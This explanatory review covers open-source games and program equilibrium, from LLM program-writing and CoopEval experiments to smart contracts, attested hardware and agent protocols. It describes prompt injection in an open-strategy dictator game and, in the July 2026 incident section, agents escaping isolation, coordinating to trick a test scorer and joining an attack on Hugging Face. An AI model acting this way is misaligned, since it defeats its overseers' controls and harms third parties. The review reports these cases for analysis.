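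The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Two programs can evidently cooperate without identical code. However, the instructions recommended starting with cooperation and suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback if the code analysis was inconclusive. This is a simpler explanation for the cooperation than similarity between the programs, because two tit-for-tat players would cooperate in every round without comparing their code.

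Both programs also came from the same model and the same instructions, so they were likely to resemble each other. A clearer test would pair one of them with a cooperative opponent whose code looked very different. If the program's cooperation depended on similarity, it should cooperate less with that opponent.

### Which objectives would spread

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used replicator dynamics to work out which of the three objectives would succeed in a population. They put the average payoffs between the types into a table A, in which each entry is what one type earns against another. If xᵢ is the share of type i and x lists all the shares, the share changes at the rate

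dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx].

The term (Ax)ᵢ is the average payoff of type i against the current population, and xᵀAx is the average payoff of the whole population.

The result depended on the base game. In the Coin Game, payoff-maximizing agents took over from every starting mixture. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents. The researchers suggest that cooperative agents did better in the prisoner's dilemma because tit-for-tat is easy to program, whereas a Coin Game strategy has to track moving players and coins.

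"Deceptive" here describes an agent's instructions, so a stable population of deceptive agents may still contain many programs that cooperate, particularly if the agents have found that deception gains them little.

The researchers call the stable populations approximate program equilibria. But the calculation compares only three sets of instructions, all given to the same model. Testing for a program equilibrium would require searching for better replies of any kind to the programs in the final population, perhaps with a stronger model.

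### Restoring cooperation without source code

If language models already cooperated in one-shot games, they would have little need for open source code. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, found that recent models almost always defect. They tested six models in four games:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Mutual cooperation pays 2 each and mutual defection 1 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator nothing.
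- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each earns that amount. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns $2 more than the lower price and the other earns $2 less than it. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, until both charge $2.
- **Trust game.** Player 1 has already invested $1 with player 2 and can invest another $4. Player 2's business multiplies the investment by four, and player 2 decides whether to share the proceeds equally. Both could get $10, but player 2 does better by keeping everything, so player 1 has no reason to invest more.
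- **Public goods game.** Each of three players has one unit, which they can keep or contribute. Contributions grow by half and are then divided equally, so a contributor gets back only half of each unit they put in. If all three contribute, each ends up with 1.5 units.

The researchers tested three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, both with and without reasoning. They also tested Qwen3-30B and GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024. All the models had instructions to maximize their own points. In one-shot games, all except GPT-4o consistently defected, usually every time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it kept its unit about 80% of the time.

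Tewolde and colleagues then added arrangements that can make cooperation rational for selfish players. With repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. With reputation, players changed partners every round but could see how a new partner had acted before. With mediation, players could let a third party choose for them according to a published rule. With contracts, they could agree on payments that depended on their actions. The models themselves proposed the mediation rules and contracts, then voted on which to adopt.

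In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. A player whose opponent delegates gets 2 for delegating and 1 for defecting. If the opponent doesn't delegate, both choices give the same payoff. This is almost the same policy as CliqueBot's, except that the mediator checks who has delegated instead of comparing source code. Tennenholtz also wrote a 2009 paper with Monderer on mediators of this kind.

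A contract can make cooperation the better choice whatever the opponent does. If anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay that cooperator 2 points, a cooperator always gets 2 and a defector always gets 1. The players need something of value to transfer and someone to enforce the payments.

Repetition also gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate. Suppose an opponent cooperates until you defect, then defects for good. If there is always an 80% chance of another round, cooperating earns an average total of 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points. Defecting at once earns 3 points and then 1 in each later round, for an average total of 3 + 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 7.

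The next table shows average payoffs across the four games, on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The second column gives the result after simulated selection, in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. The researchers couldn't run this calculation for reputation, where partners constantly change.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
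|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 32% | not available |
| **Reputation, with the records of earlier partners** | 23% | not available |
| **Mediation** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts** | 80% | 100% |

Contracts and mediation worked best in the mixed population, and repetition worked almost as well after selection. Without any of these arrangements, selection reduced what little cooperation there was. With them, models that adapted well to the rules did well together, while GPT-4o, which often made poor choices, tended to lose out. Each combination of models was run only three times, so the overall averages are more reliable than the results for particular pairs.

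Reputation was surprisingly ineffective. The models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, and more detailed records reduced cooperation further. Tewolde and colleagues had proved that reputation with the more detailed records can support full cooperation, as can repetition, mediation and contracts. As with the folk theorem for program games, the proof shows that a cooperative equilibrium exists, but universal defection is also an equilibrium.

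None of these arrangements involves reading source code, so *CoopEval* can't show whether source code would work better or worse than a contract. Tewolde and colleagues name open-source games as a possible extension of their benchmark. Their one-shot results are a useful baseline for such a test, because recent models cooperate so little without help that any effect of letting them read each other's programs should be easy to see.

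Three of the models in *CoopEval*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, are newer than those that read programs for Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner. In 2026, Kundu and colleagues tested some even newer models, such as GPT 5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but they gave their models similarity scores, or answers and explanations to compare, rather than an opponent's program. The SPARC scores therefore still cover only models from 2024 and 2025, and are a poor guide to how accurately a model from late 2026 would predict an opponent's behaviour.

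### Tournaments with visible prompts

A prompt can serve as the source code of a player that runs on a language model. If everyone knows which model will run the prompts, an opponent who reads one can try to predict how the model will respond. The opponent could run the same model on the prompt, although the answer might vary between runs.

Oesterheld organised a small "open-prompt" prisoner's dilemma tournament, which he mentions in the Cooperative AI Foundation article about spiteful incentives. He paid a prize for the top-ranked strategy, so his objection to such prizes applies here. The article doesn't report the results, so it provides no evidence that visible prompts led to cooperation.

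*The Open Strategy Dictator Game*, a LessWrong post from November 2025, invited readers to enter a similar contest. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept it. In the open version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 decides the division after reading the other player's strategy as text. The post's question is whether visible strategies would lead to conditional cooperation or to exploitation.

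A commenter expected the contest to turn into adversarial prompt-writing, in which entrants try to manipulate the model that reads their text. An entrant might write a strategy that sounds generous but contains an instruction to hand over all the money. This is called prompt injection, and it works when a model treats text it was supposed to evaluate as a command.

A proof search or an exact comparison only examines the opponent's code and doesn't follow instructions in it. A language model receives both its own instructions and the opponent's strategy as text, so it may follow instructions that the opponent has written into the strategy. An entrant who takes control of the model through such a prompt injection doesn't need to offer any cooperation in return. Measure's program in the Darwin Game attacked its simulators in much the same way, but it had to tamper with the computer's memory,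 whereas a prompt injection needs only a persuasive sentence. Organisers could limit the danger by requiring entrants to submit strategies in a restricted format, but this would give up much of the flexibility that makes language models useful as players.

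## Smart contracts and attested hardware

A tournament organiser ensures that the program a player submits is the one that plays. Outside a tournament, a smart contract can provide much of the same assurance. It is a program stored on a blockchain, a record that many computers maintain jointly. Those computers all run the stored code, and the contract can hold money and pay it out by its own rules. Ethereum is the best-known blockchain for smart contracts.

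People noticed the connection between smart contracts and open-source games early on. In *Superrationality and DAOs*, Buterin (2015), one of Ethereum's founders, asked what an organisation gains by tying its management to public code, though he warned readers that the post contained "crazy ideas". *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) explicitly linked Ethereum to Tennenholtz's program equilibrium, since Ethereum's contracts can read each other's code.

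### How well a contract fits the assumptions

The theory assumes that each program receives its opponent's code. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, point out that anyone can inspect a contract's contents at any time. Contracts on Ethereum can also read each other's bytecode, the low-level instructions that the network executes. But a person paying by hand from an ordinary account has no code for a contract to read.

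The theory also assumes that the published program is the one that runs. The network guarantees this by executing the code stored at the contract's address, but developers can build contracts that let the owner replace that code later.

Every smart contract halts, because users pay for each step of computation and the network limits the total. A contract that reaches the limit stops without completing its move. Löbian cooperation is therefore impractical on a blockchain, since it requires a proof search that Duclaux and colleagues consider impractical even on ordinary computers.

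Smart contracts fit the theory least well in carrying out actions. A contract can transfer the money it holds, but it can't make a factory deliver goods. Hubáček and Yeo, in *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, call it unrealistic to assume that a contract can access the outcome of any game played in the physical world. They cite an earlier proof that contracts alone can't guarantee a fair exchange between a buyer and a seller, because a trusted party must confirm what each did. Gans (2019), in *The Fine Print in Smart Contracts*, finds that contracts can commit people to payments but must still be designed around the incentives of whoever carries out the work.

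Hubáček and Yeo partly avoid the problem with deposits. Suppose two players want to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that the contract can't observe, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0:

1. Each player deposits 3 points' worth of money. The formula is the highest payoff the player could get in the game, minus the lowest payoff from following the contract's advice, plus 1. Here that is 5 − 3 + 1.
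2. The contract advises both to cooperate, and they play.
3. Each player reports whether the other followed the advice.
4. The contract destroys the deposit of anyone the other player reports, and returns the rest.

A player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 points but loses the deposit of 3. Players lose nothing by reporting honestly, because each player's deposit depends only on what the other reports. But this also means that one player could extort the other by deploying a second contract that files a false report unless the victim pays. Hubáček and Yeo show that a victim with equal funds can always counter such a threat, though their analysis assumes known identities and courts that punish extortion. Cooperation here depends on the deposits, and neither player's program reads the other's.

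### A contract that makes cooperation safe

*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2025) studies games in which players commit to responses to each other's actions instead of each other's code. A reaction function specifies one action for every action the other player might take. The prisoner's dilemma has four reaction functions: always cooperate, always defect, match the other player, or do the opposite.

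Each player puts their reaction function in a contract and deposits the money at stake. A coordinating contract then looks for a fixed point, a pair of actions in which each is the promised response to the other, and carries out both actions. The table shows what Column can achieve if Row commits to matching.

| Column's commitment | Fixed points | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | Both cooperate | 3 |
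| **Always defect** | Both defect | 1 |
| **Match** | Both cooperate, or both defect | 3 or 1 |
| **Do the opposite** | None | No outcome |

If Row matches, both players choose the same action at every fixed point, so Row never cooperates while Column defects. Column can't get more than 3, so if both players match, neither gains by switching to another reaction function. Both players matching is also the model's only equilibrium in which both cooperate.

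Two matching commitments are also consistent with mutual defection. FairBot appeared to have the same ambiguity, which Löb's theorem resolved in favour of cooperation. Gudmundsson and Hougaard instead assume that players judge a pair of commitments by the fixed point they like best, and require them to agree on that point in equilibrium. In a working system, the coordinating contract would have to select the fixed point. If its search started at either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, it would stop there immediately.

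A matching contract would cooperate with a player who always cooperates. Gudmundsson and Hougaard consider this an advantage over programs like CliqueBot, which cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

They also apply the idea to shared investments. Suppose three people can each invest up to 10 units, and every unit returns half a unit to each of them. If all invest 10, each gets 15 back for a profit of 5. Now suppose that two of them commit to matching the average investment of the other players:

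- If they round the average down and the third person invests nothing, their own investments fall step by step to zero, and nobody profits.
- If they round down and the third person invests 9, they also invest 9, and everyone's profit falls to 4.5.
- If they round up and the third person invests 9, they still invest 10. The third person's profit rises to 5.5.

Rounding down therefore removes the gain from investing slightly less than the others, while rounding up rewards it.

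In the general theory, any outcome can be an equilibrium when there are four or more players, including terrible ones, because players can choose reaction functions that leave no fixed point if anyone deviates. In the model, having no fixed point is worse than any outcome, so nobody deviates. For investments, Gudmundsson and Hougaard consider only players who never invest less when others invest more, which guarantees a fixed point. They sketch the coordinating contract but don't report a deployed version.

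### Contracts that depend on other contracts

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach represent a game as a tree of possible moves. A player who deploys a contract removes some of their own moves from the tree. If one player can deploy a contract, the result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower makes the best reply. If both players can, the first contract can respond to the second. This gives a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader announces a reply to each strategy the follower might choose.

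The prisoner's dilemma shows why the second contract matters. If only Row can deploy a contract, Row can commit to cooperating or to defecting. Column defects in both cases, so Row defects too, and each gets 1. If Column can deploy a contract after Row, Row's contract can commit Row to cooperate if Column's contract commits Column to cooperate, and to defect otherwise. Column gets 3 by making that commitment and at most 1 by refusing, so both cooperate.

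Row's contract needs some way to tell what Column's contract will do. By Rice's theorem (1953), no general method can decide this for every possible program. Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, point out that Row, as the leader, doesn't need a general method, because Row can demand that Column deploy one particular contract and check only whether Column has deployed exactly that contract.

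Finding the best contract can be much harder than checking one. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast method for games with two contracts in which players see every earlier move. If players can't see every move, even one contract can make the problem NP-complete, which means no fast general method is known. Players of complicated games may therefore have to settle for simple contracts.

### When committing first harms the other player

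A contract can make both promises and threats credible. In an example from Landis and Schwartzbach, player 2 has a coin and can give it to player 1 or keep it. After player 2 chooses, player 1 can trigger a nuclear war that destroys them both. If there is no war, whoever has the coin gets 1 and the other gets 0.

Without contracts, player 2 keeps the coin, because player 1 would never start the war over it. If player 1 can first deploy a contract that starts the war automatically unless the coin arrives, player 2 hands it over. The contract moves 1 point from player 2 to player 1 without increasing the total. Whoever commits first gets the coin, since player 1's threat would have been useless if player 2 had already committed to keeping it.

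The same paper finds this weakness in a published escrow contract, which holds payment during the sale of a digital file. The seller first publishes a hash of the file, a short code computed from it that in practice changes if any part of the file does. Buyer and seller each pay a deposit into the contract, and the buyer also pays the price. If the buyer disputes the delivery, the contract compares the delivered file with the hash. A buyer who disputes a correct delivery loses the price and the deposit.

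Suppose the item is worth 100 to the buyer, the price is 60 and each deposit is 20. The buyer gains 40 from an honest sale. The seller could instead threaten, by deploying a contract, to send the wrong file unless the buyer commits to disputing even a correct delivery.

- If the buyer refuses, the wrong file arrives, the buyer disputes it and gets the money back. The gain is 0.
- If the buyer complies, the right file arrives, but the buyer disputes it and loses 80. The gain is 100 − 80 = 20.

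The buyer does better by complying. The seller earns the same as in an honest sale, so only a seller willing to hurt the buyer for no extra profit would do this. Landis and Schwartzbach make that assumption explicitly. They also analyse a second escrow contract that resists the attack. An outside judge settles disputes under this contract, and a seller who provokes a false dispute might lose it because the judge sometimes makes mistakes.

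They conclude that contracts already running on major blockchains may be open to such attacks, but their evidence is a proof about one mechanism, and they don't document an actual attack. They also describe a case from their earlier work in which the first person to commit gets a transaction into the next block for free and forces the others into a lottery for the remaining space. The users all gain, but their mutual commitment is collusion against the miner, who assembles the block and would normally collect their fees.

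### Which literature the models draw on

Of these three models, only Gudmundsson and Hougaard's explicitly builds on program equilibrium. They cite Tennenholtz, Oesterheld, and Cooper and colleagues, and present reaction functions as a simpler alternative to programs that read each other's code. They don't cite Barasz, LaVictoire or Critch, who developed Löbian cooperation.

None of the 22 references in Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's paper is on program equilibrium or Löbian cooperation, and neither are any of the 13 in Landis and Schwartzbach (2024), the published extended abstract of the paper on absolute commitments. Both papers start from Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 work on market leaders. Their contracts that respond to other contracts are much like Tennenholtz's programs, but the papers' citations don't suggest that the idea came from him.

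### Checking code by its hash

Deployed contracts do inspect other contracts' code. The Ethereum instruction EXTCODEHASH returns the hash of the code at a given address. The official list in Ethereum Improvement Proposals credits it to Nick Johnson and Paweł Bylica. *EXTCODEHASH opcode* (JL, 2019), a copy of their proposal adopted for the Rootstock blockchain, gives two uses. A contract can check whether another contract's code is on a list of permitted versions, or it can analyse some code once and then accept any contract with the same code.

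MakerDAO, an organisation that runs a lending system on Ethereum, uses the instruction when its members vote to change the system. *Auditing Executive Spells*, a guide to checking these changes, includes the code. The procedure is:

1. A developer deploys an "action" contract containing the change, together with a "spell" contract that records the action contract's hash.
2. If the vote passes, the spell sends the address and hash to a "pause" contract, which schedules the change.
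3. After a delay, anyone can tell the spell to carry out the change. It sends the hash again, and the pause contract refuses to proceed if the code at that address no longer matches.

The check prevents anyone from replacing the approved code during the delay. Reflexer, another lending project, documents a pause contract that also records the hash of the scheduled code. These examples are evidence against a later entry in Ethereum Improvement Proposals, which claims that safety concerns will keep developers from using EXTCODEHASH. MakerDAO's successor, Sky, has kept the spell system. Etherscan (2025) lists a spell from May 2025 whose published source exactly matches the deployed code, and ChainSecurity's *Sky DSSExecLib Audit* covers a June 2026 version of the code library for spells.

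Checking the code matters because a contract can give false information about itself. The documentation for Protego, a tool for cancelling scheduled MakerDAO changes, warns that a malicious spell could report the wrong hash. The documentation, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, tells users to take the details from the pause contract's logs instead.

The hash comparison works like CliqueBot's, since any change to the code makes it fail. A contract can look up its own hash, so a CliqueBot on Ethereum could simply compare that hash with its opponent's and, unlike Howard's program, would not have to store its own text. But the hash doesn't cover a contract's stored data, so two contracts with the same code could differ in a stored setting that makes one cooperate and the other defect. A safe CliqueBot would have to keep any such setting in the code.

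Unlike CliqueBot, MakerDAO's pause contract checks for code that the voters approved, so two different programs can both pass at different times. The check protects one organisation's decision from tampering, and no second party offers to cooperate in return.

Ethereum's developers have also considered checks that don't require an exact match. *EIP-3541* (Beregszaszi, Bylica and colleagues, 2021) prepared for a new contract format in which the network would validate code before accepting it. Many different programs could pass, but validation only checks whether code is well formed, not whether it will cooperate.

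The new format might have made open-source games harder to play, because one of its basic principles, according to another entry in Ethereum Improvement Proposals, was to prevent contracts from reading each other's code. Developers debated this ban in *EOF proposal*, where one participant argued that it would require a new level of abstraction above individual instructions. A later variant, described in *EOF "Option D" Summary*, would let contracts in the new format keep reading and hashing code.

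### Remote attestation

Smart contracts are public and slow. Remote attestation offers a similar guarantee for a program on a private machine. It is a hardware-signed statement of which code the machine is running, and it typically works like this:

1. The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads the program into a protected area of memory.
2. The other party sends a fresh random number, so that the machine can't reuse an old answer.
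3. A key protected by the hardware signs the hash and the number together.
4. The other party checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.

Intel's SGX, one such system, reports both a hash of the protected program and the identity of whoever signed it before release. A company can therefore require one exact program, much as CliqueBot does, or accept any program from a developer it trusts. The second option is more flexible, but it relies on trust in the developer and doesn't prove what the program will do.

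Attestation could still support a program like FairBot. If the hash matches published source code, the other party knows exactly which program it faces and could then try to prove, as a separate step, that the program will cooperate. People already do something similar when they audit a contract by hand and then approve its hash. An entry in Ethereum Improvement Proposals suggests indexing contracts by hash, partly so that auditors can vouch for the code itself. The automatic check then looks only for an exact match, but it relies on an earlier judgement about how the code behaves.

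Attestation binds the owner less tightly than a smart contract does. The owner can switch the machine off, cut its network connection or give the program false information. The other party must also trust the manufacturer, and anyone who extracts a signing key can forge attestations for programs that never ran.

No deployed system on a blockchain or attested hardware appears to have two parties' programs cooperate because each has proved that the other will. Blockchains do use proofs for other purposes. Hubáček and Yeo describe fraud proofs, which show that someone published the wrong result of a computation. These proofs concern a computation that has already run, while FairBot needs a proof of what its opponent will do.

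### Owners who can change the code

A contract can't bind its owner if the owner can replace it. One common design uses a proxy, a contract that stores the address of a second contract and forwards every call to it. The owner can change the system's behaviour by storing a different address, which leaves the proxy's own code and its hash unchanged.

Suppose Row publishes a proxy that forwards to a matching contract. Column checks the proxy's hash, finds the expected value and commits to cooperate. Row then redirects the proxy to a contract that defects. Column's check would still succeed if repeated, so this is an undetectable deviation of the kind that defeats cooperation in Duclaux and colleagues' theorem. To prevent it, Column would have to check both the proxy and the contract behind it, and make sure Row can't redirect the proxy before the game ends.

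Real systems differ in how quickly their owners can change or shut down their contracts. At DeFi Saver, a service for managing loans on Ethereum, a group of key-holders can shut down contracts. According to DeFi Saver's *Pause Control*, the group can also switch an address back to the previous version of a contract with no waiting period. This is a sensible defence against bugs, but it means nobody can rely on the current code staying in place.

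Changes to MakerDAO normally take effect only after a delay. MakerDAO's *Governance Module* says there is no way to bypass this delay, but its *Governance Pause Delay* adds that developers can exempt some functions with extra engineering, and have done so. Reflexer says its own delay gives people affected by a decision time to respond, for instance by leaving or using a veto. A delay could protect a cooperative arrangement in the same way if the game ends, or the other player can withdraw, before the new code takes effect.

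### Bribes that cost almost nothing

Even if code is permanent once deployed, an outsider can pay players to choose different code beforehand. With the usual payoffs, a player facing a matching contract gets 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so an outsider would have to pay more than 2 to buy one defection.

A conditional bribe can be much cheaper. DanielVarga (2015), in *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, shared one such scheme on LessWrong. In DanielVarga's summary, an attacker wants help to steal 25 bitcoins from everyone and promises 25.01 bitcoins to each person who helps, but only if the attack fails. Helping is then the better choice whatever the others do, so everyone helps, the attack succeeds and the attacker owes nothing.

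The same trick would work against a pair of matching contracts. Suppose an outsider deploys a contract that makes two promises before the players choose between matching and always defecting. A player who commits to defecting while the other commits to matching will receive 2.01. If both commit to defecting, each will receive 0.01. Row's payoffs, including the bribe, are now:

| | Column matches | Column always defects |
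|---|---|---|
| **Row matches** | 3 | 1 |
| **Row always defects** | 3.01 | 1.01 |

Row does better by defecting whatever Column does, and the same is true for Column. Both therefore commit to defecting, and the outsider destroys 4 points' worth of cooperation for 0.02. The outsider must show that the 2.01 is available, and could do so by depositing it in the bribing contract. If both players have already deployed matching contracts that they can't change, the offer comes too late. If a contract is upgradeable, the offer can still work for as long as the owner can replace the code.

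## Pricing software and AI agents in use

Many sellers let software set their prices, and companies are beginning to let AI agents buy services and delegate work to each other. In both cases the parties can face something like a prisoner's dilemma, but they are playing an open-source game only if their programs respond to each other's code. Pricing software generally responds to rivals' prices, and the main protocol for AI agents lets each agent keep its inner workings hidden.

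### What pricing software responds to

Suppose two shops sell the same product, and each can charge a high or a low price. Their daily profits are the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Each shop earns 3 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 5 and its rival earns nothing. Cooperation between the shops means keeping prices high, which is worse for their customers.

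A shop that cuts its price gains only until the other shop reacts. Suppose it compares its profits over the next ten days, and that its rival will also switch to the low price after noticing the cut:

- If both keep the high price, the shop earns 30.
- If it undercuts and the rival takes six days to react, it earns 6 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 34.
- If it undercuts and the rival reacts within an hour, it earns about 10.2.

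If the rival takes L days to react, undercutting earns 10 + 4L, so it is profitable only when L is more than five. Software that checks competitors' prices every hour can therefore keep prices high without reading anyone's code. It relies on the ordinary threat of retaliation in a repeated game, which is stronger when rivals react faster.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple learning programs can discover this threat by themselves. In their simulations, each program received only the prices from the previous period and learned by trial and error which price earned the most over time. The programs ended up charging more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the high level.

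The simulations also help distinguish cooperation that depends on repeated play from program equilibrium. When the programs gave little weight to future profits, most of the extra profit disappeared. Two CliqueBots would still cooperate under those conditions, because they don't rely on retaliation in later rounds.

Stephanie Assad and colleagues found evidence in a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They couldn't observe which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how stations set prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose if both had apparently adopted the software, but not if only one had. The increase took about a year to appear, which suggests that the programs, or the people adjusting them, were learning how the other station would respond. The researchers had price records but not the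 software itself, so they couldn't establish exactly what rule any station followed.

Prices can be high without a threat of punishment. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay examined online retailers of allergy medicines, some of which could change their prices every hour while others changed them only daily or weekly. The faster retailers tended to charge less. In Brown and MacKay's model, a slow seller knows that its fast rival will promptly undercut whatever price it sets. It therefore has less to gain from a low price, and both sellers charge more than they would if they set prices at the same time.

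Their model comes closest to the theory of program games, because the sellers choose pricing rules instead of prices. However, each rule takes the rival's price as input. Such a rule is a reaction function, like those that Gudmundsson and Hougaard put into smart contracts, and not a program that reads another program.

The pricing systems in these studies are not a practical use of program equilibrium, because they respond to a rival's prices and not to its code. If one seller switched to a completely different program that charged the same prices, the rival's software would behave as before, while a CliqueBot would detect the change and defect. If the new program were going to undercut the rival tomorrow, the rival's software would respond only after the lower price appeared, although a program that read the new code could respond today.

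Sellers who buy software from the same supplier are a harder case, since each may have a good idea of the rule the other follows. But their programs are conditioning on each other's code only if they check what software the rival is running and charge different prices depending on the answer. The supplier may be coordinating its customers even if the programs don't do this.

### What AI agents disclose to each other

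AI agents are programs, usually built around a language model, that can carry out tasks with tools such as email or a payment service. Agent2Agent, or A2A, is the main open standard for agents that work with other companies' agents. Google published it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. According to Ghumare's developer guide *A2A v1.0* (2026), IBM's rival protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, and version 1.0 became final in March 2026. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* reports that companies are using it in production.

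The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists "Opaque Execution" among its guiding principles, meaning that agents work together "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* counts this opacity as an advantage because it helps protect private data and intellectual property. A company that sells an agent's services may not want to publish the prompts and code that make the agent valuable.

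An agent publishes an Agent Card, a short file at a standard web address. The card gives the agent's name, its provider, a description of its skills, the addresses where others can reach it, and how they must identify themselves. A sample card that Ghumare reproduces lists only one skill, "Say hi". An agent may also offer logged-in clients a longer card, which adds things like further skills but not source code.

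Some entries on the card affect how the agent must respond. If a card doesn't offer push notifications, for example, the agent must return an error to any client that asks for them. But the card has no standard entry for how the agent will behave when its interests conflict with the client's. Google Cloud lists a version number and digital signatures among the card's fields. A signature can help a client confirm who issued the card and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't establish which program is running at the agent's address.

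After sending a request, the client receives either a direct reply or a task number. It can then follow the task through states such as "working", "completed" or "failed", and receives whatever the agent produces. According to Ghumare, it doesn't get the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. The client can therefore judge the results and switch to another agent, which is again the logic of repeated games and reputation.

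The programs described earlier would find little to work with in this setting:

| | What it needs | What A2A provides |
|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | The opponent's exact text | A card that a different agent could copy |
| **DupocBot** | Code about which it can prove things | No code |
| **ε-grounded FairBot** | Answers from the same program that will later play | Answers from an agent whose program may change |

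The last row is the closest to feasible, because an A2A client can at least send questions. But the protocol doesn't require an agent to later act in line with its answers.

A2A doesn't rule out an open-source game. Developers can write extensions that carry information beyond the core protocol, so two companies could agree to exchange source code or remote attestations of what their agents are running, but they would have to add this themselves. Another widely used standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), doesn't provide this exchange either, since it covers how an agent uses tools and data rather than how one agent delegates work to another, as A2A does.

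### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep isolated found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity test. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report published by the evaluation organisation METR, found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how to trick the test's automatic scorer. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

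Duclaux and colleagues cite these apparent sacrifices as a motivation for studying open-source games, but they aren't evidence that the agents reasoned about each other's code. The agents coordinated through messages, and they joined the attack because they expected the research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". It also isn't clear that they faced a prisoner's dilemma. A general method of fooling the scorer would have helped all of them, and recruiters sought out agents that had little budget left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so those agents gave up little by ending their own runs.

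### Checking actions instead of agents

If companies won't reveal how their agents work, one alternative is to control what the agents can do. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes that two parties sign a contract in a formal language and run the agent inside a sealed environment called the Airlock. To use a tool, the agent must supply a proof that the action complies with the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is valid.

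Their main example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and send the passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee until the work is done. In an illustrative session, the agent behaves as follows:

1. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock rejects the booking.
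2. It asks for a rating from an AI model that both parties chose in advance. The hotel gets 5, and asking again gives the same answer.
3. It finds another hotel, which gets 8, proves that a €900 booking keeps to the contract, and books it.
4. It tries to collect the fee before the visa arrives. It can't prove that the work is complete, so the Airlock refuses.
5. Once it has booked all three nights and the consulate has granted the visa, it proves completion and the Airlock releases the fee without asking the family.

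The family can't withhold payment once the work is done, and the agency can't collect it before then. Neither needs to know whether the agent is honest, because the contract limits honest and dishonest agents in the same way.

The proofs are also used differently from those in Löbian cooperation, where each program searches for a proof about its opponent. Under a proof-carrying contract, the agent that wants to act has to find a proof about the action it proposes, not about its whole program. The other side only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding it. Ciliberto and colleagues build on proof-carrying code, a 1997 technique in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe.

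The proposal shifts the parties' trust to the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool does. The parties can use remote attestation to confirm which version of the Airlock is running. They also have to write a formal contract that captures what they want, because the Airlock will enforce even a bad one. Ciliberto and colleagues have published code and Lean proofs, but so far they have developed the method only for one agent under one contract. They present it as a foundation for future agreements between agents.

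### The Lean-Verified Handshake

*Lean-Verified Handshake*, a proposal from the 2026 ICML conference, starts from the theory of program equilibrium but drops the requirement that agents read each other's code. Ondras argues that this requirement makes the theory unusable for opaque agents based on language models. He instead proposes a wrapper, a layer of software through which all the agents must act. Each agent attests "cooperate" or "defect" to the wrapper, and the attestation is binding.

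The theorem concerns the stag hunt, a game in which cooperation is best for everyone but risky. In one example, two players get 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Neither player wants to defect if the other is sure to cooperate. But if the other is equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperating averages 2 and defecting 2.5, so cautious players may both defect.

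A wrapper could remove the risk by cooperating for both players if both attest "cooperate", and defecting for both otherwise. A player's payoffs would then be:

| | The other attests "cooperate" | The other attests "defect" |
|---|---|---|
| **You attest "cooperate"** | 4 | 2 |
| **You attest "defect"** | 2 | 2 |

Attesting "cooperate" is never worse and sometimes better. Ondras proved in Lean that his wrapper has this property in every two-player stag hunt, including those with unequal payoffs, and in a class of stag hunts with more players. He also proved that mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium where no other outcome would help some players without hurting others. In the example, both players attesting "defect" is also an equilibrium, because neither can change the result alone.

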